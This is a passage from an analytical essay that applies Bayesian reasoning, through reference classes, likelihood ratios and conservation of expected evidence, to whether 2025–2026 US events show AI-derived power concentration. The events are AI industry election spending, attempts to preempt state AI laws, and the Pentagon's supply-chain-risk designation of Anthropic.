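Let E be the event that donors from the AI industry spend at least $79 million on congressional races in one election cycle. Suppose P(E | C) = 0.8. The analyst then needs P(E | O) and can look for it in at least four places.

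The closest comparison is crypto, another young technology industry that wanted favourable federal rules. The crypto group Fairshake spent more than $133 million in the 2024 elections, a record for an industry-funded group, according to The Nation. Estimates for the whole crypto industry in 2026 range from White's $170 million to roughly $200 million in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Both figures are more than twice the AI total. An analyst who uses crypto as the reference class might give E a probability of 0.9 under O.

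Leading the Future is partly a copy of Fairshake, and Fairshake's own two cycles are not independent precedents. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* (2025) notes that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's founders, had been Fairshake's spokesman. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is a chief backer of both. The comparison shows that an industry can spend on elections this way without AI, but not how often industries do.

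A broader class covers all single-industry campaigns. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent about $200 million and won Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them avoid treating their drivers as employees. Two years later, online betting companies spent well over $100 million on a measure to legalise their business in the state and lost by more than four to one. However, social media companies faced years of hostile bills in Congress after 2016 and built nothing like Fairshake. A probability of 0.6 seems reasonable for this class.

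The AI total is small compared with what individual megadonors give. Elon Musk gave $486 million in the 2026 cycle, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Primera Hora's *Elon Musk donó $515 millones en elecciones de medio término* puts the figure at $515 million and adds that a super PAC later returned $20.3 million. Of the 40 candidates to whom he gave at least $100,000, two won. A few people give enormous sums in most recent cycles, so an analyst might assign a probability of 0.7 to a newly rich industry producing donors who can together give $79 million.

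Although Musk also owns an AI company, his giving looks more like partisan spending than AI lobbying. He gave at least $215 million of the money to support one Republican in the Texas Senate race, and he has interests in cars, rockets and, since he led the administration's cost-cutting drive, government. An analyst could disagree and include his gifts, which would make the AI total seven times as large, but should decide before seeing how that changes the ratio.

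The last class is all corporate political money. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies gave so little when the government controlled trillions of dollars. Candidates, parties and other groups had spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, and most campaign money came from individuals. The three concluded that people mostly give because they enjoy taking part in politics. They also reviewed around 40 studies of how members of Congress voted and found little evidence that contributions affected those votes. If the typical industry spends little on elections, the probability of E might be only 0.1.

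| Reference class | Illustrative P(E given O) | Likelihood ratio if P(E given C) is 0.8 | Posterior for C from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto's Fairshake | 0.9 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Single-industry campaigns | 0.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Individual megadonors | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% |
| All corporate political money | 0.1 | 8 | 77% |

The same spending is very slight evidence against C in the first row and strong evidence for it in the last. Much of the difference comes from an easily missed mistake. The 0.8 was an estimate for AI in particular, an industry with immense wealth, a few dominant owners and a Congress that might soon write its rules, while the 0.1 was for an industry about which the analyst knows nothing. Wealth and looming regulation make political spending more likely under O too, but the last row accounts for these background facts only in the numerator of the ratio.

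The 2003 findings are also out of date as a base rate because they predate the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which let companies spend unlimited amounts on elections. Corporations put about $737 million into the 2026 midterms, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported by HR NEWS. That is 40% of everything they have spent on federal elections since the ruling.

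### Choosing a class before seeing the answer

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works well for life insurance, which has data on millions of lives, but less well here, because the narrowest class, AI industries in American elections, has only one member. An analyst can still follow some rules that make it harder to reach a convenient answer.

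The first is to describe the event in neutral terms before looking for comparisons, for example as "at least $79 million from one industry's donors on congressional races in a single cycle". That wording excludes Proposition 22, which was a state measure. Including it would require widening the description to cover state politics and adding the AI industry's state spending.

Next, the analyst should choose the class by features that existed before the spending and would encourage it under O, such as sudden wealth, concentrated ownership and pending regulation. The size of the spending must not be one of them, because a class chosen that way is certain to show big spending. Fairshake, Proposition 22 and Musk come to mind because the sums were so large. Social media companies belong in the comparison because they didn't spend this way.

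The definition should exclude features specific to AI, because C and O differ on whether they matter. The analyst should write down the class and keep it when the next news story arrives. If two classes both seem reasonable, the analyst should report a range that covers both.

By these criteria, the best reference class is industries that were newly rich, had a few large owners, and faced major new regulations after 2010. Crypto spent heavily on federal races, the app companies spent heavily in California, and social media companies mostly relied on lobbying. Industries since 2024 deserve more weight because they could copy Fairshake. Online betting companies also copied it, funding a super PAC called Win for America, as Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* describes. This suggests a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 under O.

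Under C, people with AI-derived power would probably still buy advertisements, which are cheap for them, though they might need them a little less. A probability of 0.7 to 0.9 for this much spending under C allows for both considerations. The likelihood ratio for the amount of spending alone is then between about 0.8 and 1.5.

### How the donors used the money

AI companies' leaders also funded opposite sides of the same argument, and much of the roughly $21 million that the two networks spent in the Bores race went to countering each other. O explains this easily, since companies with different products and reputations want different rules. It fits less well with a small group gaining control. But C doesn't require the whole industry to act together, because one faction could be the group gaining control. Both networks also promote AI, so a Congress that listened only to them would be choosing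 between two versions of what AI donors want.

The networks then mostly withdrew from close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, although Leading the Future had $34 million available in late October. The Graham campaign was a late exception. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to repeat his gift, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

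Ordinary donors behave this way when their advertisements become an embarrassment. If the companies had AI systems that could win over voters in ways that hired consultants could not, the close races would have been the obvious place to use them. However, this behavior is also compatible with C, because the donors may have decided that primaries offered better value and that friendly members in safe seats were enough to block a bill. Blocking a bill is much easier than passing one in a Senate where most bills need 60 votes, so even if Congress passed no AI regulation, that would be weak evidence of unusual power.

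The public had also turned against the industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning in several states after campaigning against the centres. Public hostility alone doesn't rule out C, since people can resent a power they can't check, but here voters did check the industry, at least at the ballot box.

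The defeats are weak evidence about the AI industry's political influence. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats in a year when voters were unhappy about the economy and about Trump, so many Republicans with AI money would have lost whatever the donors did. Crypto donors faced the same conditions in Ohio, where they spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won. The defeats are evidence that AI money could not overcome a bad year for Republicans, which would be hard for any industry to do.

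The retreat, the defeats and the division between the networks should count as one piece of evidence, since public hostility probably contributed to both the retreat and the defeats. Suppose that, once the industry had decided to spend, a pattern like this had a 50% chance under O. Under C, the chance might have been 30% to 45%. It should be lower under C because AI-derived power ought to produce more victories, but not much lower, because that power might operate through the White House or government contracts and have little to do with elections. The likelihood ratio of C to O is then between 0.6 and 0.9, which is mild evidence against C.

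### The case that the spending is unprecedented

Campaign-finance reformers were more alarmed. Tiffany Muller, the president of End Citizens United, told Scripps News that "we have just never seen the kind of spending on this scale". In the same report, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center said that a very small group of people was behind the spending and would benefit from it once the new Congress took office.

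Some features of this spending are unusual. Leading the Future became one of the largest single-issue groups in the country within about a year of its founding. The two networks spent over $21 million on one candidate in a House primary. A few people supplied much of the money, so a handful of decisions in California could change which candidates appeared in television ads in Manhattan.

However, "never" is wrong as a claim about scale. Fairshake spent more in 2024, when AI had no comparable network, and about twice as much in 2026. The Campaign Legal Center itself writes that AI donors are following crypto's model and that oil and drug companies spent lavishly for decades. Olson's theory predicts that political money will come from the few people with the most to gain, so a small number of donors isn't a sign of AI-specific power either. Almost any event is unprecedented if its class is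 narrow enough, and the AI industry's first big election campaign could happen only once, whichever hypothesis is true.

The reformers have a stronger argument about the stakes. If AI is as dangerous as some of its developers believe, weak regulation could do far more harm than a favour to a sugar company or a bookmaker, even if the lobbying is identical. This is a reason to worry about what the money may cause, such as a law that leaves AI developers without outside supervision, but it doesn't make the spending better evidence for C. Ghosh's prediction about the new Congress can't be checked until that Congress sits in January 2027.

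### A range for the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for the amount of spending ranges from 0.8 to 1.5, and the ratio for how the donors used it and what happened ranges from 0.6 to 0.9. Multiplying the two ranges gives an overall likelihood ratio of roughly 0.5 to 1.4. They can be multiplied because the second is already conditional on the decision to spend. All of these figures are illustrative judgements.

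A 30% prior for C would move to between 18% and 38%. With the earlier illustrative values, P(X) would move from 9.5% to between 7.6% and 10.6%, not counting any effects of the spending itself. The lower part of the range fits someone who thinks Fairshake's success made it almost inevitable that the AI industry would copy it. Someone who thinks most industries in AI's position would have stuck to lobbying, and who blames the November defeats on a bad year for Republicans, would be nearer the top.

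## The attempts to override state AI laws

Leading the Future spent money on elections partly to win national AI rules that would override the states' own. Lawyers call this preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, so Congress could override state AI laws with a single statute. A president acting alone has much less power to do so. From 2025 onwards, Republicans in Congress, the White House and a federal agency all tried to stop states from regulating AI, but by December 2026 Congress had passed no such statute. An observer who treats these attempts as evidence for C has to decide what their failure shows.

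### From a ten-year freeze to a federal floor

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans put into a large budget bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would have replaced the states' AI-specific laws with essentially nothing. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November.

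President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

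On 1 July 2026, exactly a year after the Senate vote, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposed statement, federal regulation already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

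Meanwhile Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would set federal safety rules for AI developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They released a draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that AI safety groups objected immediately, and that one was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state. Trahan's office says that she and Obernolte narrowed the preemption in response to criticism.

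They introduced the narrower version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. States could no longer give those developers new duties on openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. In return, the largest developers would face annual audits and continuous outside assessment, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

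On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the override into a federal minimum, which would override only state laws less protective than the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December. Bills expire at the end of the Congress that considers them, so any version will have to be reintroduced in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

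At a panel on 1 December, a Republican state lawmaker, a technology lobbyist and EPIC's director disagreed about preemption, but none predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) gives their reasons.

### What the states did

States kept legislating on AI throughout these attempts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Legislators introduced more in 2026, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

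In Connecticut, the CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing in March and in May asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill that went further than the California and New York laws by requiring independent audits of AI developers. It was awaiting the governor's signature in mid-June, and in July Bullock listed it among the existing state laws.

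Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act, which was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act and, according to Broadband Breakfast, so did the Justice Department. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it dropped important testing requirements. The Associated Press wrote a month after the signing that the White House had given no sign of taking any state to court under the executive order, which is hard to reconcile with a Justice Department suit. Whether the department sued matters because Colorado is the best candidate for a case where the order worked.

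The White House also helped stop a bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill went no further. Four months later, Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back.

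### How often industries ask for an override, and how often they get it

Companies that sell across the whole country would rather follow one rule than fifty, and they would rather follow a weak rule than a strong one. A federal override can give them both. Several industries have asked for one:

| Industry and issue | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tobacco, health warnings | In 1965, 18 months after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, Congress required a mild warning on packets and barred states from requiring any other |
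| Internet companies, taxes | The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 froze new state taxes on internet access for three years, 19 months after its sponsors introduced it; Congress later made the freeze permanent |
| Marketers, junk email | The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 overrode most state spam laws, including a strict Californian one that was about to take effect; Congress had been considering spam bills since 1997 |
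| Food companies, warning labels | A bill for uniform national labels passed the House in 2006 and died in the Senate |
| Chemical companies, toxic substances | In 2016, three years after a bipartisan bill, they accepted stronger federal powers in exchange for limits on state rules |
| Food companies, genetically modified ingredients | The Senate blocked an override in March 2016 and passed a compromise version four months later |
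| Technology companies, privacy | After California passed a strict law in 2018, they sought a national one; bills in 2022 and 2024 stalled |

Requests to override state laws continue outside AI. In April 2026 a Republican congresswoman released a draft bill that could override state limits on PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, in food packaging. Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026) explains that the bill would displace any state rule "not identical to" the federal one.

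It is therefore normal for an industry to ask the federal government to override state laws, though not universal. American insurers have mostly defended state regulation. The president's involvement needs a separate ordinary cause, but it also has precedents. In 2018, during Trump's first term, the Justice Department sued California over its net neutrality law within hours of the governor signing it. A reasonable estimate of the probability of a serious federal attempt under O is 0.75 to 0.9.

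Winning quickly is less common. The AI campaign had lasted about 19 months by December 2026, and only two of the seven campaigns in the table (29%), those on tobacco and internet taxes, succeeded within about that time. The true rate is probably lower, because people remember laws that passed better than bills that failed. AI companies also faced an unusually hostile public. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. These considerations suggest a probability of 0.1 to 0.2 that an attempt would have succeeded by now under O.

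Both probabilities should be somewhat higher under C. State laws are one of the remaining checks on AI developers, so a group with AI-derived power would have good reason to attack them. A probability of 0.85 to 0.95 seems fair for an attempt, and success might have had a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. The probability of success should not be much higher, since the group might have power over the White House but not the Senate. The group might also belong to the part of the industry that supports state safety laws, and welcome the override's failure.

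### Conservation of expected evidence

An observer can't expect to become more confident in a hypothesis by looking at evidence. If they could, they should raise their confidence now and save themselves the trouble of looking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named this principle conservation of expected evidence in a 2007 essay. It follows from the ordinary rules of probability. C is either true along with the event E or true without it, so the two cases must add up to the prior:

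> P(C) = P(C | E) × P(E) + P(C | not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each. That average must equal the prior, so if E would count for C, its absence must count against C, just as the missing dinner counted in the minister's favour. The two changes needn't be the same size. An event that the observer strongly expected can raise the probability of C only a little, while its absence can lower it a lot.

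Nobody might try to override state AI laws, or somebody might try and either succeed or fail. It helps to define success before looking at what happened. Here it means a federal law or court ruling, by December 2026, that stopped states from enforcing their AI safety laws without putting comparable federal rules in their place. Passing Trahan's floor would not have counted as success.

The tree below starts from a 30% prior for C. The probability of an attempt is 0.9 under C and 0.8 under O. An attempt, if made, succeeds with probability 0.4 under C and 0.2 under O. These four figures are illustrative values from the ranges above. Multiplying along each branch gives the second and third columns, so "attempt succeeds" under C is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. The fourth column weights those two columns by the prior.

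| Result | Probability if C | Probability if O | Overall probability | Posterior for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 17.6% |
| Attempt succeeds | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 49.1% |
| Attempt fails | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 26.6% |

Multiplying each posterior by its overall probability gives 3.0, 10.8 and 16.2 percentage points, which add up to the 30% prior, as the principle requires.

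An observer following events as they happened would have raised the probability of C from 30% to 32.5% after the attempt, then lowered it to 26.6% after the attempt failed. The first change is small because an attempt was likely under both hypotheses. If the industry and the White House had left state laws alone, the observer would have lowered the probability by about 12 points.

An observer who hears about every attempt but never asks how it ended would count six: the moratorium, the executive order, the White House framework, the June draft, the FTC statement and the FRONTIER Act. If the observer gives each a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, and multiplies them, the probability of C rises from 30% to 46%. Part of the error is treating six moves in one campaign as six separate pieces of evidence. The rest comes from ignoring the failures, which is easy to do because attempts make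 the news more reliably than bills that fail quietly.

### Whether persistence is a sign of power

Someone who believes C could reply that the failures matter less than what came after them. Most causes would not survive a vote of 99 to 1, but this one came back within months, and the president took it up. On this view, only an unusually powerful group could continue after such a heavy defeat.

Testing this reply requires estimating how likely another attempt was under each hypothesis after the Senate vote. The reasons for wanting an override remained, and the growing number of state bills strengthened them. The CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions, but an industry that believes anything close to it will keep paying lobbyists after one defeat. Food companies tried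 again within four months of losing in the Senate. If another attempt had a probability of 0.9 under C and 0.85 under O, the likelihood ratio would be 1.06, which would raise 26.6% to about 28%.

The reply must also satisfy conservation of expected evidence, so if persistence favours C, giving up must count against C. A believer who would have explained a quiet year by saying that the industry no longer needed Congress can't also treat a busy year as evidence for C. Yudkowsky gave an example of this mistake in another 2007 essay, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, because it suggested that they were waiting to strike together. Sabotage would also have counted against them, so neither sabotage nor its absence could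 have cleared them.

The content of the later attempts is more informative than their number. In Congress, the override shrank from a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, to a three-year freeze on laws about AI development, to three kinds of duty for frontier developers, and then to a federal floor. Each later version also offered more in return than the moratorium had. Bullock describes the June draft as a compromise in which Obernolte accepted real federal oversight and Trahan accepted broad preemption, and says neither appeared to have their party leaders' backing. Sponsors who lack the votes have to make concessions like these, whereas a group whose power was growing should have been able to hold out for better terms.

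Some members of the president's own party also opposed the effort. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

The executive attempts fit the reply better because their scope did not shrink. The FTC's theory in July 2026 was at least as sweeping as the December 2025 order. But O predicts that a president who loses in Congress will turn to executive orders, and Trump did so on subjects unrelated to AI. It would be different if AI had made the order easier to enforce, for example by letting a small team in Washington review and challenge every state's laws without the lawyers this work normally takes. Nothing in the published accounts of the task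 force suggests that AI did this.

### Ranges for the attempts and the outcome

The attempts alone have a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 under C and 0.75 to 0.9 under O, which gives a likelihood ratio between about 0.9 and 1.3. The six attempts count once, as a single campaign, and the range is wide enough to include the small effect of persistence.

The attempts had a 0.6 to 0.8 probability of failing under C and a 0.8 to 0.9 probability under O, which gives a ratio between about 0.7 and 1.0. But opponents of regulation got some of what they wanted in Colorado and Utah without a federal law. Both results have plausible ordinary explanations. Polis had asked for changes to Colorado's original law when he signed it, and legislators in other states were also giving up on broad rules about AI bias. In Utah, a Republican White House pressured a Republican state Senate. Still, such victories would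 be slightly more likely if AI had strengthened the industry or the president, so the top of the range should rise to about 1.1.

Multiplying the two ranges gives a range of about 0.63 to 1.43, which would move a 30% prior for C to between 21% and 38%. With the earlier illustrative values, P(X) would move from 9.5% to between 8.2% and 10.7%.

These figures don't account for what a federal law might change. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a developer's work on a frontier model, or its internal use of one, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That could stop a company from secretly exploiting a system nobody else had. It could also give a president leverage over companies he disliked, although the bill requires written findings, sets time limits and allows appeals to the courts. Neither effect should move P(X) much while the bill hasn't passed.

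A successful override in 2027 would be more informative than one in 2025. Democrats will control Congress, and their leading bill would protect the stronger state laws, so a sweeping override is now unlikely under O. If its probability in 2027 is 0.05 under O and 0.15 under C, an override would have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of C. Another year without one would have a ratio of 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.9, so anyone who would count an override as evidence for C should also count its absence as weaker evidence against C.

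## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In the elections and the fight over state laws, AI companies wanted something from the government, but in early 2026 the government wanted something from Anthropic. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally given to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Observers have described this as a contract dispute, as revenge on a critic and as a step towards mass surveillance. These descriptions have different likelihood ratios, so an analyst has to choose how to describe the event before calculating how far it should move an estimate.

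### From a contract to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon knew these terms when it gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

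In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of domestic surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

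Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

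Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it.

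The government did not behave as if it feared Anthropic. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's case for the designation, emailed Amodei new contract language and said the two sides were "very close". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

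### Opposite rulings on similar laws

Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. It challenged the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined to suspend it on 8 April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's order. The appeals judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

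Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it. Lin said the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but could not impose a government-wide ban and a boycott on a company for criticising it.

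The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but thought the statute applied to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that he worried a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it.

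Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. According to the National Law Review, the Pentagon had left Anthropic alone through the company's years of AI safety advocacy, and Katsas concluded that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. He doubted that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation much, since the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion.

In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because the statute lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The phrase would then not apply to an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat.

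Both rulings can stand because they apply different statutes, only one of which requires an adversary. The rulings conflict more seriously on motive and the facts. Lin found that the restrictions in the Pentagon's version of Claude existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. She also found that one incident of refused requests had occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Katsas, by contrast, relied on Anthropic's ability to enforce its restrictions through training.

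The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's order still blocks Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same panel or with all its active judges. Its petition argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

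The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, and the three reversals, though relevant, do not give a base rate without a count of the similar petitions that the court denied.

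### How the description changes the ratio

Anyone writing about these events has to choose how to describe them. The table gives illustrative probabilities that an event fitting each description would happen in the United States during 2025 and 2026. The last column uses a 30% prior for C.

| Description | Probability if C | Probability if O | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
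| A government punishes a contractor | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 30% |
| A government uses a foreign-threat power on a domestic firm | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 35% |
| A government demands AI without limits on domestic surveillance (meaning limits set by the supplier) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 35% |
| A government demands AI without limits on domestic surveillance (meaning that it wants AI in order to watch its citizens without restraint) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 56% |

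The first description has no diagnosticity because federal agencies bar contractors every year, mostly for fraud or bad work. The second is much less common. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) discusses a more typical use of supply-chain powers, against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. But rarity alone doesn't favour C, because an administration that likes to stretch its powers might use these against an American company whether or not AI had made anyone more powerful.

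The last two rows describe different events in the same words. Hegseth's policy required every AI supplier to allow all lawful uses, and the law permits some domestic surveillance. A defence department that objected to any supplier conditions would have written the same clause, so the probability under O is as high as 0.6. It is somewhat higher under C because officials whose power came from AI would have more reason to remove a supplier's limits on its use.

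The last row describes officials who set out to get AI for unrestrained surveillance. That purpose would be better evidence for C, because surveillance by AI needs fewer willing people than surveillance by human agents. But nothing in Lin's account of the negotiations establishes that officials had this purpose. An analyst who applies the last row's ratio of 3 to the clause has assumed the purpose, which is the most incriminating part of the evidence.

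The second and third rows also overlap. Suppose, for simplicity, that the government would not have used a foreign-threat power on a domestic firm without first making the demand, and that after making it, the government had a one-third chance of using the power under either hypothesis. One third of 0.75 is 0.25, and one third of 0.60 is 0.20, which are the figures in the second row. The designation's ratio of 1.25 then comes entirely from the demand, so the designation adds no separate evidence for C. Multiplying the two ratios would give about 1.6 and raise the probability of C to 40%, when the right figure is 35%.

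### When detail helps

A more detailed description is always less probable than a vaguer one that includes it. This makes detailed stories sound like strong evidence, but a detail may be equally improbable under C and O. The rule for adding a detail D to an event E is:

> ratio for E and D = ratio for E × [P(D | E, C) / P(D | E, O)]

Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on a Friday. Adding "on a Friday" to the description of the event cuts its probability under each hypothesis to perhaps a fifth of what it was, so the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same. The announcement on social media, the size of the contract and the insults in Trump's post don't change the ratio either. These details make the event memorable and may help to distinguish one ordinary explanation from another, but they are no more likely under C than under O.

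The ratio would be much higher if the Pentagon had wanted Claude because its human analysts had refused to spy on Americans, since C predicts that AI will replace people who can refuse. Some of the known details lower the ratio. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so Anthropic did not have exclusive control over a technology the military needed. The government also had to bargain for months over a contract and then use procurement law, as it would have with a truck manufacturer.

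Using the vaguest description would avoid these choices, but it throws away information. The ratio for a broad description is the average of the ratios for the narrower events within it, weighted by how probable each would be under O. If we treat the punishment of some contractor as certain, the probability that a foreign-threat power is used is 0.25 under C and 0.20 under O, a ratio of 1.25. The probability that no such power is used is 0.75 under C and 0.80 under O, a ratio of about 0.94. The weighted average is 0.20 × 1.25 plus 0.80 × 0.94, which is 1.0, the figure in the table's first row.

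An analyst should therefore include every known detail that C and O predict differently, whichever of the two it favors. Someone who includes the surveillance clause but leaves out the competing suppliers will overestimate the ratio, even if everything in the description is true.

### Three ordinary explanations

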